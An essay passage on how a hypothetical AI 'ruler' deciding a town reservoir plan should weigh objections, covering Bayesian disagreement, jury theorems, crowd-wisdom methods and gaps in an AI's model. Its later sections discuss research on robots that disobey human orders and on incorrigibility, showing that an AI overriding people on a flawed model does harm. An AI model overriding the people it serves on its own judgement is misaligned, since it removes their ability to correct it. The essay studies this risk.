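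How well an objector argues may be a poor measure of how much weight a surviving objection deserves. Psychological research suggests that people often reason about politics towards a conclusion they want, and that more capable people do this better, finding more convincing justifications for what they already think and cleverer grounds for ignoring evidence against it. In 2019 the philosopher Bjørn Hallsson pointed out that an intelligent and well-informed opponent may therefore be a worse guide to the truth on a political question than a mediocre one. He regarded this as a puzzle with no comfortable solution, because intelligence and knowledge are normally reasons to listen.

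Mulligan, in *A Bayesian solution to Hallsson's puzzle*, replies that a person's ability matters only through its effect on two likelihoods, which are how likely they would be to deny a claim if it were true and how likely if it were false. If a brilliant partisan would deny human-caused climate change whatever the evidence, her denial should not move you. A mediocre partisan is less good at explaining evidence away, so his denial deserves more weight because the facts could have changed his mind. Suppose you are 80% confident that humans are changing the climate, and he would deny it with probability 0.7 if it were true and 1 if it were false. His denial should lower your confidence to 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1), or about 74%.

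If a hydrologist who has campaigned against dams for thirty years has an answer to everything the ruler says, this may show only that she is good at finding answers. The doubts of a shopkeeper who came to the hearing undecided, followed the argument and remained unconvinced may be better evidence against the ruler's case. Hallsson's point concerns politically charged questions, though, so the hydrologist may still be reliable about the leakage rate of a clay lining, where she has no side to defend.

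The puzzle is more troubling when applied to the ruler. If abler reasoners are better at defending what they already believe, then the ruler, as the ablest reasoner in the region, should be especially good at defending its own plan. It may not have the loyalties that distort human reasoning about politics, but it has already reached a conclusion and is very good at finding support for it. Mulligan's calculation applies here too. If the ruler could have produced an equally convincing 400-page case for keeping the wells, then the quality of its case for the reservoir is no evidence that the reservoir is better. It could test this by having a copy of itself that hasn't been told its decision write the best case for the wells, then asking outside experts to compare the two cases.

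### When the ruler may dismiss an objection

Priest (2015), in *Inferior Disagreement*, argues that someone better placed may set a disagreement aside only if she can explain it by her own advantage. Professors Smith and Jones disagree about admitting a graduate applicant, and only Smith has read a damaging letter of recommendation. He may dismiss Jones's view because he has good reason to think the letter would change it. Dixon and Spade are hockey recruiters who disagree about which of two players deserves a scholarship. Dixon has watched eight games and Spade seven, but nothing unusual happened in the game Spade missed. Dixon has better evidence, but it doesn't explain why they disagree, so he should lower his confidence and look again.

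The same goes for advantages in skill. If a student tells a professor that page two of his essay has a comma where it needs a semicolon, his greater knowledge of grammar doesn't explain why she thinks so. She can spot such errors, and people overlook their own. Priest thinks the professor should lower his confidence less than if a colleague had said it, but should check the page just as carefully.

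Before the hearing, the ruler can reasonably think that a resident objects because she hasn't seen the test results. If she studies them and still objects, that explanation fails. The ruler can still claim that she reasons badly, but this claim is much easier to abuse because it would fit any objection. In the Cumbrian dispute, officials could have blamed the farmers' criticisms on their lack of scientific training. The farmers did lack it, but that had nothing to do with whether hill sheep would thrive in a fenced plot. A ruler with a blind spot would probably also find its own account of the resident's mistake convincing.

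Priest's test therefore needs to be stricter for a ruler. Before it dismisses a surviving objection, the ruler should

- name the specific error that the objector is making,
- predict from that error what she will say about other cases, and find that she does say it, and
- confirm that it is an error by a check that does not rely on the reasoning in dispute.

Requiring the ruler to predict what she will say next rules out vague diagnoses such as "she is not very bright." The outside check is needed because the ruler could describe her reasoning perfectly and still be wrong about the plan. If her objection fails these tests, and she would have made the error whether or not the plan was good, the objection has a ratio of 1. The ruler may then go back to 95%, but no higher, since catching her mistake is not evidence for the reservoir.

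### The three doors

A dispute over a puzzle shows how the stricter test works. In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine, answered a reader's question now known as the Monty Hall problem. In a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. He then lets you switch to the remaining door if you want. Vos Savant said you should switch, because switching wins two times in three. Thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her that the chances were even. She explained her answer again in later columns, and many still rejected it.

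She was right, if the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch. Your first choice is right one time in three. The other two times, the host has to leave the car behind the remaining door, so switching wins.

Vos Savant could not dismiss the letters by pointing to her intelligence, and some of the writers knew more mathematics than she did. But she could name their error, which was to assume that two closed doors must be equally likely because there are two of them. People who make this error can be expected to get related questions wrong too. If there were 100 doors and the host opened 98 that he knew to hide goats, they would still put the chances at even, although switching would win 99 times in 100. They would also think it makes no difference whether the host knows where the car is. It does, because if he had opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat,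 the chances really would be even.

Vos Savant asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game and count the wins, an easy check that didn't require anyone to accept her argument or any theory of probability. The results supported her. In 300 rounds, switching should win about 200 times if she was right and about 150 if her critics were, a gap too large to put down to luck.

The same test would have kept a reader with a better objection from being dismissed. The question as *Parade* printed it did not say that the host always offers a switch. If he offered one only to players who had picked the car, switching would always lose. A reader who raised this would have given the right answer for 100 doors, so vos Savant's diagnosis would have led to a false prediction about him. Classroom games would not have answered his objection, because whoever ran them had already decided how the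 host behaves. A ruler that grouped objectors by their conclusion would have put him with the thousands who had miscounted the odds, and would have missed a gap in its own statement of the problem.

In the reservoir case, suppose a resident says the wells are safe because her family has drunk from them for forty years. The ruler thinks she is overlooking that the contaminant takes decades to cause illness and makes only a few people ill. If the ruler is right, she should be equally relaxed about a well in the next valley where nobody has fallen ill, even though a laboratory she trusts has found it contaminated. If she says she would never drink from that well, the ruler has misunderstood her objection. She may doubt that the ruler's samples came from the wells people use. Whichever explanation is right, a laboratory she chooses can take new samples from her kitchen tap.

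### When no outside check exists

Some disputes can't be settled by a test like counting the wins. No one can check how much rain will fall in eighty years, and the ruler's other climate models may share the first one's faults. The ruler may still be able to name an error and predict what the objector will say, but it can't confirm that she made the error, so it should keep giving her objection some weight.

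The AI can give the objection partial weight, based on how often its diagnoses have proved correct when someone could check them. Suppose it believes that a resident would object to any plan, and that 80% of its past diagnoses of this kind turned out to be correct. It should be 95% confident in the reservoir if it is right about her and about 68% confident if it is wrong, so its overall confidence should be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 68%, or about 90%. If nobody has ever checked its diagnoses, it should give her objection the same weight as any other objection that survived a full explanation, which leaves it 86% confident.

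The ruler can also break the dispute into parts, since a disagreement about rainfall in eighty years may depend on whether the model gets the past thirty years right. It should write down its diagnosis and what it expects to happen, so other people can judge both when the evidence comes in. In the cemetery case, it should not assume there is an error to find, because the objection may rest only on values.

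## Many objectors and how their objections count together

A ruler that knows how much one objection should count still has to combine the objections of a whole town. Counting the objectors is not enough, because the same number can be evidence against a plan in one case and evidence for it in another.

### The people who do not object

Suppose the ruler asks ten residents about the reservoir. As before, each would still object after the explanation with probability 0.6 if the plan were wrong and 0.2 if it were right. Suppose also that they judge independently, so that once you know whether the plan is right, one resident's answer doesn't help you predict another's. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so if all ten object, the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, and the ruler's confidence in the plan falls from 95% to about 0.03%.

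If only four of the ten object, the six who accept the plan also give the ruler evidence. Each of them would accept it with probability 0.4 if it were wrong and 0.8 if it were right, so each acceptance halves the odds that the plan is wrong. Each objection triples those odds. Together, the ten responses multiply the odds by 3⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 81/64, or about 1.3, so the ruler's confidence hardly changes.

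| Objectors out of ten | Combined ratio | Ruler's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 94% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 71% |
| 6 | 46 | 29% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.03% |

With these figures, the answers count against the plan only if more than about 39% of the people asked object. So if a town asked all 10,000 of its residents and 3,000 objected, the result would be strong evidence for the reservoir, even though 3,000 is a large crowd.

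Silence counts as acceptance only if people had a real chance to object. If two of the six quiet residents never opened the explanation, the ruler should leave them out, and the ratio rises to 81/16, or about 5. The ruler should not treat ten unprompted letters as if it had asked ten residents and all ten had objected. About 2,000 residents would object even to a good plan, and all ten letters may come from them.

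### Objectors who share a reason

Real residents do not judge independently. Mulligan illustrates why this matters with three professional bettors who have picked winners equally often. The first two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the third uses a mathematical system built on past results. Each is 80% confident that the same horse will win. The first bettor learns nothing from the second, whose answer she could have predicted from her own. The third reached the same answer by a different method, so she should become more confident. With plausible figures, Mulligan's formula raises her confidence to 92%. If the other two had shared a method that she didn't use, she should have counted them as one person.

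A rough formula extends this to larger groups. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every two of them have correlation r, then their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × r]

Ten objectors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent objectors. Raising the ratio of 3 to the power of 1.8 gives about 7, so the ruler's confidence falls to about 72%, rather than the 0.03% it would reach if all ten were independent. Adding more people changes little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, even 10,000 objectors count as about 2.

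The formula comes from averaging estimates, and using its result as an exponent is a shortcut. Easwaran and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for their rule of multiplying odds, in which two people whose opinions always match each get half the usual weight. Mulligan objects that their weights also have to express how able each person is. In his example, you are 40% confident of a claim and someone better placed is 70% confident. If you double the weight of her opinion for that reason, you end up 78% confident, which is more than she is.

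A single correlation also leaves out why people agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whether or not the plan is good, that a false rumour about water bills has made all ten residents object. Otherwise they judge independently. If all ten object, the rumour is by far the most likely reason, so the combined ratio is only about 1.05 and the ruler remains about 95% confident that the plan is good. If only seven object, the rumour can't be the reason, because it would have made all ten object. The ratio is then about 273, and the ruler's confidence falls to about 6%. A real rumour would miss a few people, which would make the difference smaller, but no formula that only scales down a head count could give seven objections more weight than ten.

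### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting large numbers of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version. People vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance of being right, above one half, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each person is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%.

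If the theorem applied to the town, a majority against the reservoir would make it almost certain that the ruler was wrong, no matter how much better it reasoned than any one resident. But the theorem assumes that votes are independent, and they almost never are. Even if a secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes, those votes still have common causes, such as a misleading report or a hot, noisy hall.

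Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that adding jurors who judge from the same evidence makes the majority more likely to read it as an ideal observer would, but cannot correct the evidence itself. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You will suspect that the evidence is misleading, and so expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If half of all defendants are guilty and even an ideal observer would be misled in one case out of ten, a unanimous guilty verdict can never justify more than 90% confidence, so a court that required 95% could not convict no matter how many jurors agreed.

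When the ruler fully explains its case for the reservoir, residents are in much the same position because they all judge the same published case. Even if they all rejected it, the ruler could learn at most how an ideal reader would judge that case.

Objections based on residents' own observations don't have this limit. Fifty people who found mud in fifty different wells contribute fifty observations, unless they all used the same faulty kit, while fifty people who object to page 40 contribute only one. The ruler should therefore count the two kinds of objection separately. Discussion usually makes each person better informed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it also gives people more sources in common. This is another reason to poll residents before the explanation as well as after it.

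Condorcet's condition that everyone is equally reliable fails too. Suppose the ruler is right 95% of the time and two residents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among the three would be right only 89% of the time, because the residents would sometimes outvote the ruler when it was right. If the ruler instead weighed each answer by its reliability, four such residents would all have to object before it thought the plan more likely bad than good. The ruler starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the plan is good. Each objection divides those odds by 7/3, so three objections divide them by about 13 and four by about 30.

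Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem from weaker assumptions, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. A ruler that accepted it would have a reason to hear from more residents, but not to treat any majority as proof.

### How many objections the ruler expected

Some people object to almost everything. Mulligan's point that an opinion you expected should not change your mind also applies to crowds. Before announcing a plan, the ruler should therefore predict how many people will object, then compare that prediction with the number who do.

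Suppose the town has 50 districts of 200 people, and the ruler expects 40 objectors in each if the plan is good, or 2,000 in all. Instead, 2,050 people object. If they judge independently, the total would typically differ from 2,000 by about 40 through chance alone, so a ruler that looked only at the total would see nothing unusual. But one district has 90 objectors, and the other 49 have 1,960 between them, exactly as expected. The typical chance variation within a district (the standard deviation) is the square root of 200 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 5.7. The district with 90 objectors is therefore nearly nine standard deviations above its expected figure, which chance would almost never produce.

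However, neighbours talk to each other and read the same notices, so their objections may be correlated. If the correlation between any two residents of a district is 0.05, the standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of 1 + 199 × 0.05, to about 19, so the district is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 districts, about one good plan in six would produce a district like that by chance, and at a correlation of 0.1 most good plans would.

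The ruler can use the counts from the other districts to estimate how correlated neighbours' judgements are. If those counts mostly lie between 30 and 50, neighbours are judging almost independently and the count of 90 needs explaining, but it probably doesn't if they range from 10 to 80. The ruler should also decide in advance how to divide up the town, because if it tries enough divisions by street, age and occupation, it will find an unusual group somewhere.

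A cluster of objections in one district shows that something is different there, perhaps the rock beneath it or a persuasive campaigner. The ruler has to ask the people there why they object before it can tell how much the cluster should lower its confidence.

### Finding a minority that knows more

People who know something important may not live near each other. If a few hundred of them are scattered across the town, no district will stand out, and the majority will outvote them.

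Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find such a minority. They ask each person to answer a question and predict what share of other people will give the same answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in that state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most others to get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and "no" is surprisingly popular.

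The method assumes that people are more likely to vote for an answer if it is correct than if it is not. Suppose 60% would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these two figures but are unsure which applies will predict a figure between them. In reality 60% say yes, which is less than almost everyone predicted, so the correct answer is "no".

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In their idealised version of the two questions, the votes and confidence levels are identical, and only the predictions differ:

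| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The researchers tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items, using panels of 12 to 51 people. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer, but each of those questions named the state's largest city, and questions like that mislead majorities. On general knowledge it made only 14% fewer, partly because the panel, recruited online, predicted nearly even splits on most questions.

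Art prices show how a shared assumption can mislead a group. Most artworks are cheap, so people who see an unfamiliar one guess low. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance, because it counted their shared assumption once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

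A ruler could use the method on questions that nobody can check for decades, since it doesn't require the right answers to past questions. Residents supply the predictions, so the method doesn't depend on the ruler's own forecast of how many will object. But it can only draw on what residents know, and if their evidence is misleading, the answer it picks may be wrong.

Looking for surprisingly popular answers can also pick out a minority that is mistaken. Suppose the dam is a good plan, but 15% of residents object because they believe a false story that it would stand on an earthquake fault. The rest have never heard the story. Those who believe it predict that 15% will object, and the others predict 5%, so the average prediction is 6.5%. Objecting is therefore surprisingly popular, even though the plan is good. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone knows how many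 people would object to a good plan and to a bad one. A ruler should therefore treat a surprisingly popular objection as a reason to find out what the objectors believe, not as proof that they are right.

### When people learn that persistence works

Once residents know that objections that persist after an explanation lower the ruler's confidence, anyone who dislikes a plan has a reason to keep objecting, whatever they think of the explanation. If a quarter of the people who would otherwise accept the plan object anyway, the probability of an objection rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when the plan is wrong and from 0.2 to 0.4 when it is right, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.75.

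| Share of accepting residents who object anyway | Likelihood ratio | Ruler's confidence after one objection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 86% |
| A quarter | 1.75 | 92% |
| Half | 1.33 | 93% |
| All | 1 | 95% |

The ruler may not notice that people have changed their behaviour. If the reservoir is a good plan and half of those who accept it object anyway, about six residents in ten will object. A ruler still using the old figures would drop to 29% confidence that the plan is good. With the correct figures, 0.8 and 0.6, it would be about 98% confident.

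Even people who only want the right decision can have a reason to misreport their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who believes the defendant is guilty but votes to acquit. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight jurors split evenly, in which case four competent people think he is innocent. A resident could similarly reason that her objection matters only if very many others object, in which case the plan is probably bad. Most people in a large town are unlikely to reason this way, since one person's answer will rarely decide anything and many people care about saying what they think.

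*Voting in Search of the Public Good* proves that large majorities are very reliable if people do a little better than chance on average, but only if each votes on their own judgement and not with a bloc. A ruler could therefore count a campaign of 500 identical letters as one objection. But neighbours who organise may compare their well tests and discover a pattern that none of them could have seen alone. If the ruler discounted every organised group, it would discourage people from sharing what they know.

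The ruler could instead question a random sample of residents privately. Nobody would gain by turning up to every hearing, and an organised group would have only its share of the sample. However, a sample of 200 spread evenly over the 50 districts would include only four people from each. In the district with 90 objectors, the ruler would expect about two of the four to object, compared with the usual one, so it would probably miss the cluster. It could use the sample for the town as a whole and keep a separate channel for local reports.

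The ruler could also pay people for honest answers. Prelec and colleagues recommend a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that prove more common than predicted. People earn the most under this rule by answering honestly. But a landowner who would lose her farm to the reservoir might answer dishonestly, giving up a small payment for a chance to stop it.

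The ruler could also require a deposit from objectors and return it if the objection proved sound. This would discourage frivolous objections, but it would also stop poor residents from objecting. In addition, nobody could settle an objection about rainfall eighty years from now soon enough to return the money.

The ruler could give weight only to objections that come with a reason someone can check. A resident would then gain nothing by repeating herself, and an inspection would expose a false claim about a cracked rock. But this rule would disadvantage people like the hill farmers, who cannot put all their knowledge into words. The ruler could ask them about particular cases instead, but that takes more of their time than signing a petition. Anyone who wants delay could also keep giving the ruler things to check.

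## Objections that show the ruler's model lacks something

The ruler can estimate an objection's likelihood ratio only if it can imagine the plan being wrong in the way the objector means. If the ruler's model is misspecified, it leaves out something that matters and so cannot represent the truth. The ruler could then apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still learn nothing from its objectors.

### How a perfect reasoner can fail to learn

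Bayes' rule shifts probability among the possibilities a reasoner has already listed, but it never adds new ones. Suppose the ruler assumes that residents care only about clean water and low costs. It proposes a reservoir, a road and a pumping station, each of which beats the alternatives on both counts. All three would disturb old graves, which its model leaves out. One resident objects to all three. Because the ruler's model contains no reason for her to object, it can only conclude that she is mistaken each time.

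Suppose also that the ruler thinks half the residents are careful and wrongly object to one good plan in ten, while the other half are careless and wrongly object to four in ten. Three objections in a row are 0.4³ ÷ 0.1³ = 64 times as likely to come from a careless resident, so the ruler becomes about 98% sure that she is careless. Its arithmetic is correct, but it will listen to her less as she keeps defending the graves.

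The ruler can't work out why someone objects just by choosing the simplest explanation, because "she is careless" is very simple and may still be wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general claim.

### Obedient robots and inferring robots

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when a robot should follow a person's orders. In their model, both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. At each step she orders the robot to do something, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. (In the off-switch game, an earlier model, the robot decides only whether to let a person switch it off.)

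An option's value to a person is the sum of its features, weighted by how much she cares about each one. The robot knows the features and has to infer the weights from her orders. She orders better options more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an option is proportional to e^(value ÷ β), so she almost always orders the best option when β is close to 0 and orders almost at random when β is large.

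Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra value it obtains on average over following every order. Only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive advantage. They prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of the weights never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person ever slips. The robot could always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects more value from something else. As it learns the weights, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person. In the long run its advantage is larger with people who slip more often, though it learns from them more slowly.

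This does not prove that the ruler should overrule people who reason less well than it does, because the robot calculates what to expect using its own model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the robot's beliefs about the weights are correct.

An invented example shows both the proof and its weakness. In it, a resident gives clean water and savings a weight of 1 each and the cemetery a weight of 4.

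| Option | Clean water | Savings | Cemetery spared | Value to her | Value if the model omits the cemetery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir in the valley | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reservoir in the uplands | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Keep the wells | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose that over many such decisions she orders the upland reservoir 80% of the time and, by mistake, the wells the other 20%. An obedient AI gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8 on average. An AI that knows all three features works out what she wants, always builds in the uplands, and gets 8. An AI whose model omits the cemetery notices that she usually orders a reservoir and infers that she values clean water more than savings. It then builds in the valley, where the water is just as clean and building costs less. It believes this improves on her orders, but it gets only 5.

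Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations that varied how many features the robot knew about. At each step the person chose among ten options with ten features, with β set to 2 and the weights and features drawn at random from a normal distribution. A robot that also tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the right model, and still reached the largest possible advantage in the end. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. They conclude that giving a robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few.

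Their model fits some of the ruler's disputes better than others. It assumes a person who knows exactly what she wants, which is roughly true of the resident in the cemetery dispute but not in the aquifer dispute. It also includes only one person, whereas a ruler would face people who want different things.

### Testing the model during a trial period

A robot can check its own model if it estimates the weights by picking those that would have made the person's orders most likely, ignoring any opinion it held beforehand. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows the first order it hears whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It also acts the same way however error-prone it assumes the person to be, whereas a wrong assumption about this can mislead the theoretically optimal robot.

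If the robot's model includes everything that matters, it should follow nearly every first order. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it been the only one. If the share it would have followed is well below 100%, its model probably lacks something, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. In the simulations, the robot did better with this test than without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

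The theorem also implies that the test misses small gaps in the robot's model. Suppose the robot had ten options and knew only one of the ten features. Only the options that ranked highest and lowest on that feature could be best under any weight. A person who cared mostly about other features would order one of those two only about two times in ten, so the robot would soon notice that its model lacked something. But suppose it knew nine of the features. Just as three points on a sheet of paper are the corners of a triangle unless they lie on a line, ten options described by nine features are almost always the corners of a shape, and each corner is best under some set of weights. Any order she gave would then fit the robot's model, so the robot would pass the test while ignoring something she cared about.

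An AI ruler's model would typically have thousands of features and only a few options, so it could explain almost any single objection. If a resident rejects the reservoir, the ruler could suppose that she cares a great deal about her water bill. The ruler learns more from several decisions together. If the same resident supports a more expensive road because it goes round the churchyard, concern about her water bill can hardly explain both choices.

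Carey describes a gap in an AI's model that more orders would never reveal. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two options, but the model treats them as the same option. The AI predicts her choices perfectly, then picks the worse option every time once the trial is over. Similarly, a ruler whose model had a single entry for "reservoir" would count residents who asked for the upland site as supporters of any reservoir, and then flood the valley.

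### Later work on finding gaps

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimated both what a person wanted and how well its model could explain her behavior. For a robot arm learning to carry a cup to a table, the model included the goals of moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When someone gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot identified the goal with fairly high confidence. In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from a person's body, no mixture of the three goals explained the movement, and the robot's confidence was low for all of them. It could therefore tell a clumsy person from one who wanted something outside its model.

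Bobu and colleagues admit that a gap in the model is harder to detect when the model is richer, because a rich model can explain almost any one piece of human input as a goal plus a little noise. It then takes much more input to show that no single goal explains all of it.

The robot's response to a gap in its model matters as much as finding the gap. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, but that in other settings it might dismiss corrections it cannot explain. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) likewise recommends learning less from such corrections, and found that this reduced unintended learning. That is sensible for a robot arm, which could learn the wrong lesson from an accidental nudge, but a ruler that did the same would ignore the objections that could show what its model lacked. The 2018 paper accepts that a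 robot should ideally identify the missing feature too.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use a language model to find features missing from a robot's model. The language model received descriptions of what a person did and what the robot would have done. It proposed a feature that might explain the difference and wrote code to measure it. The robot then estimated the weights again, and the process repeated until its behaviour came close enough to the person's. In three simple simulated worlds, where the missing features were a stove, lava and water, the method scored at least 0.99, where 1 is the best possible score, even after the researchers moved the robot's goal.

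Most people would think of avoiding lava, so those cases were easy. The stopping rule in the simulations also compared behaviour on the true list of features, which a ruler would not have. A language model trained on much the same text as the ruler might overlook the same things.

Another approach is to ask people. If a person teaching a robot to carry coffee passes a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with 12 people, the robot's understanding of the goal improved slightly when it named the feature, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its understanding got slightly worse when it only asked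 for more demonstrations, or first showed people what it would do.

However, the robot could ask only about features on a list of candidates, and in some of the simulations a language model first removed those a typical person would not think necessary. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses detected gaps to choose what to ask people next, also assumes such a list. If the cemetery is not on the ruler's list, asking about the items on it will not help. The ruler also needs to ask open questions, such as what a resident would miss if the valley were flooded.

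People may not think of everything until they see a plan. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used two simulated games to study blind spots that arise when an AI's representation of its world is incomplete. Corrections identified the AI's mistakes directly, while demonstrations sometimes never reached the situations where it made them. Similarly, a ruler could watch residents draw water for years without learning how they felt about the local cemetery, because nobody had yet proposed to flood it.

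Once the ruler knows what its model is missing, it should add that information rather than simply hand the decision to whoever noticed the gap. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a system that leaves some cases to a human expert is less accurate than one that combines its own data with the fact that only the expert knows. If a resident knows where the graves are and the ruler knows where the rock can hold a dam, the best site may be one that neither would have chosen alone.

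### A limit on confidence

The ruler can take account of a gap before it knows what the gap is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability if her argument is sound. The actual probability also depends on what happens if it isn't:

probability = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

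In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They note that allowing for a flawed argument also lowers very high probabilities.

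Suppose there is a 2% chance that the ruler's model is faulty. If its credence in the reservoir is 0.9999 when the model is sound and 0.5 when it is faulty, its overall credence should be 0.98 × 0.9999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.99. A stronger case within the model cannot raise this above 0.99. To go higher, the ruler would need reason to think a fault is less likely or less harmful.

Suppose residents raise an objection that is twenty times as likely if the model is faulty as if it is sound. The odds of a fault rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of about 29%. If the objection has no other bearing on the plan, the ruler's confidence in the plan falls to 0.71 × 0.9999 + 0.29 × 0.5, or about 86%. A ruler that assumed its model was sound, and treated the objection as twenty times as likely if the plan was bad as if it was good, would still be 99.8% confident.

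| Chance of a fault before the objection | Credence before | Chance of a fault after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 17% | 92% |
| 2% | 99% | 29% | 86% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 51% | 74% |

If the ruler's plans usually turned out well even when its model was faulty, so that the figure was 0.9 instead of 0.5, its credence would fall only to about 97%.

The ruler cannot use its model to work out the chance that the model is flawed. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument about the first one. They use outside evidence instead, such as the rate at which journals retract papers. One statistical model put this rate at 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is higher.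 They also consider a physics safety analysis with about 30 steps, which would have a 0.3% chance of a flaw even if the chance of error at each step were only one in 10,000. At the same error rate, the ruler's 400-page case for the reservoir would have about a 2% chance of a flaw if it had 200 steps.

They recommend adding independent arguments, so that one may hold if another fails. They also suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove the assessment wrong. A second case for the reservoir would help the ruler only if it didn't rely on the same list of what matters to residents as the first.

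### Which objections point to a gap

The ruler has to estimate how much more likely an objection is if its model is faulty than if it is sound. Suppose it plans to shut off the town's water between 2 and 5 a.m. for a month while it connects the reservoir. Its records show how much water each household uses in a day, but not at what times. It expects complaints from people with young children, and gets them. It also gets two from bakers in different parts of town, who say they can't make their dough.

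The ruler could not have predicted the bakers' complaint, because its model doesn't include the time of day when people use water. To notice such a failure, it has to write down in advance which reasons it expects and from whom. Otherwise, it will probably find a way to fit the complaints into the model once they arrive.

The two complaints also come from people in similar circumstances. Careless mistakes should be scattered across the town, while a variable missing from the ruler's model affects the people whose lives depend on it. The 90 objectors in the earlier example shared a district, but they could as easily have shared a job, an illness or a religion.

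Finally, the two bakers give the same reason for objecting. Suppose that people who mistakenly object to a sound plan give any of 20 reasons about equally often. Two of them, questioned separately, would give the same reason about one time in 20. If the model lacks something both have noticed, they would almost always give the same reason, so a match is about twenty times more likely than if both are mistaken. That would justify the factor used above. Many faults would be harder for residents to notice, though, and a match should then count for less.

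A false rumour would produce a match too. But rumours spread between people who talk to each other, so a match is stronger evidence if the bakers have never met. The ruler can also ask bakers who haven't complained to describe a normal night's work. If they mention needing water at 3 a.m. unprompted, a rumour is an unlikely explanation.

A gap in the ruler's model may produce none of these patterns. If a town had only one baker, nobody else could confirm what she said. So the ruler should check a specific and surprising claim even when it comes from one person, especially if checking is as easy as visiting a bakery.

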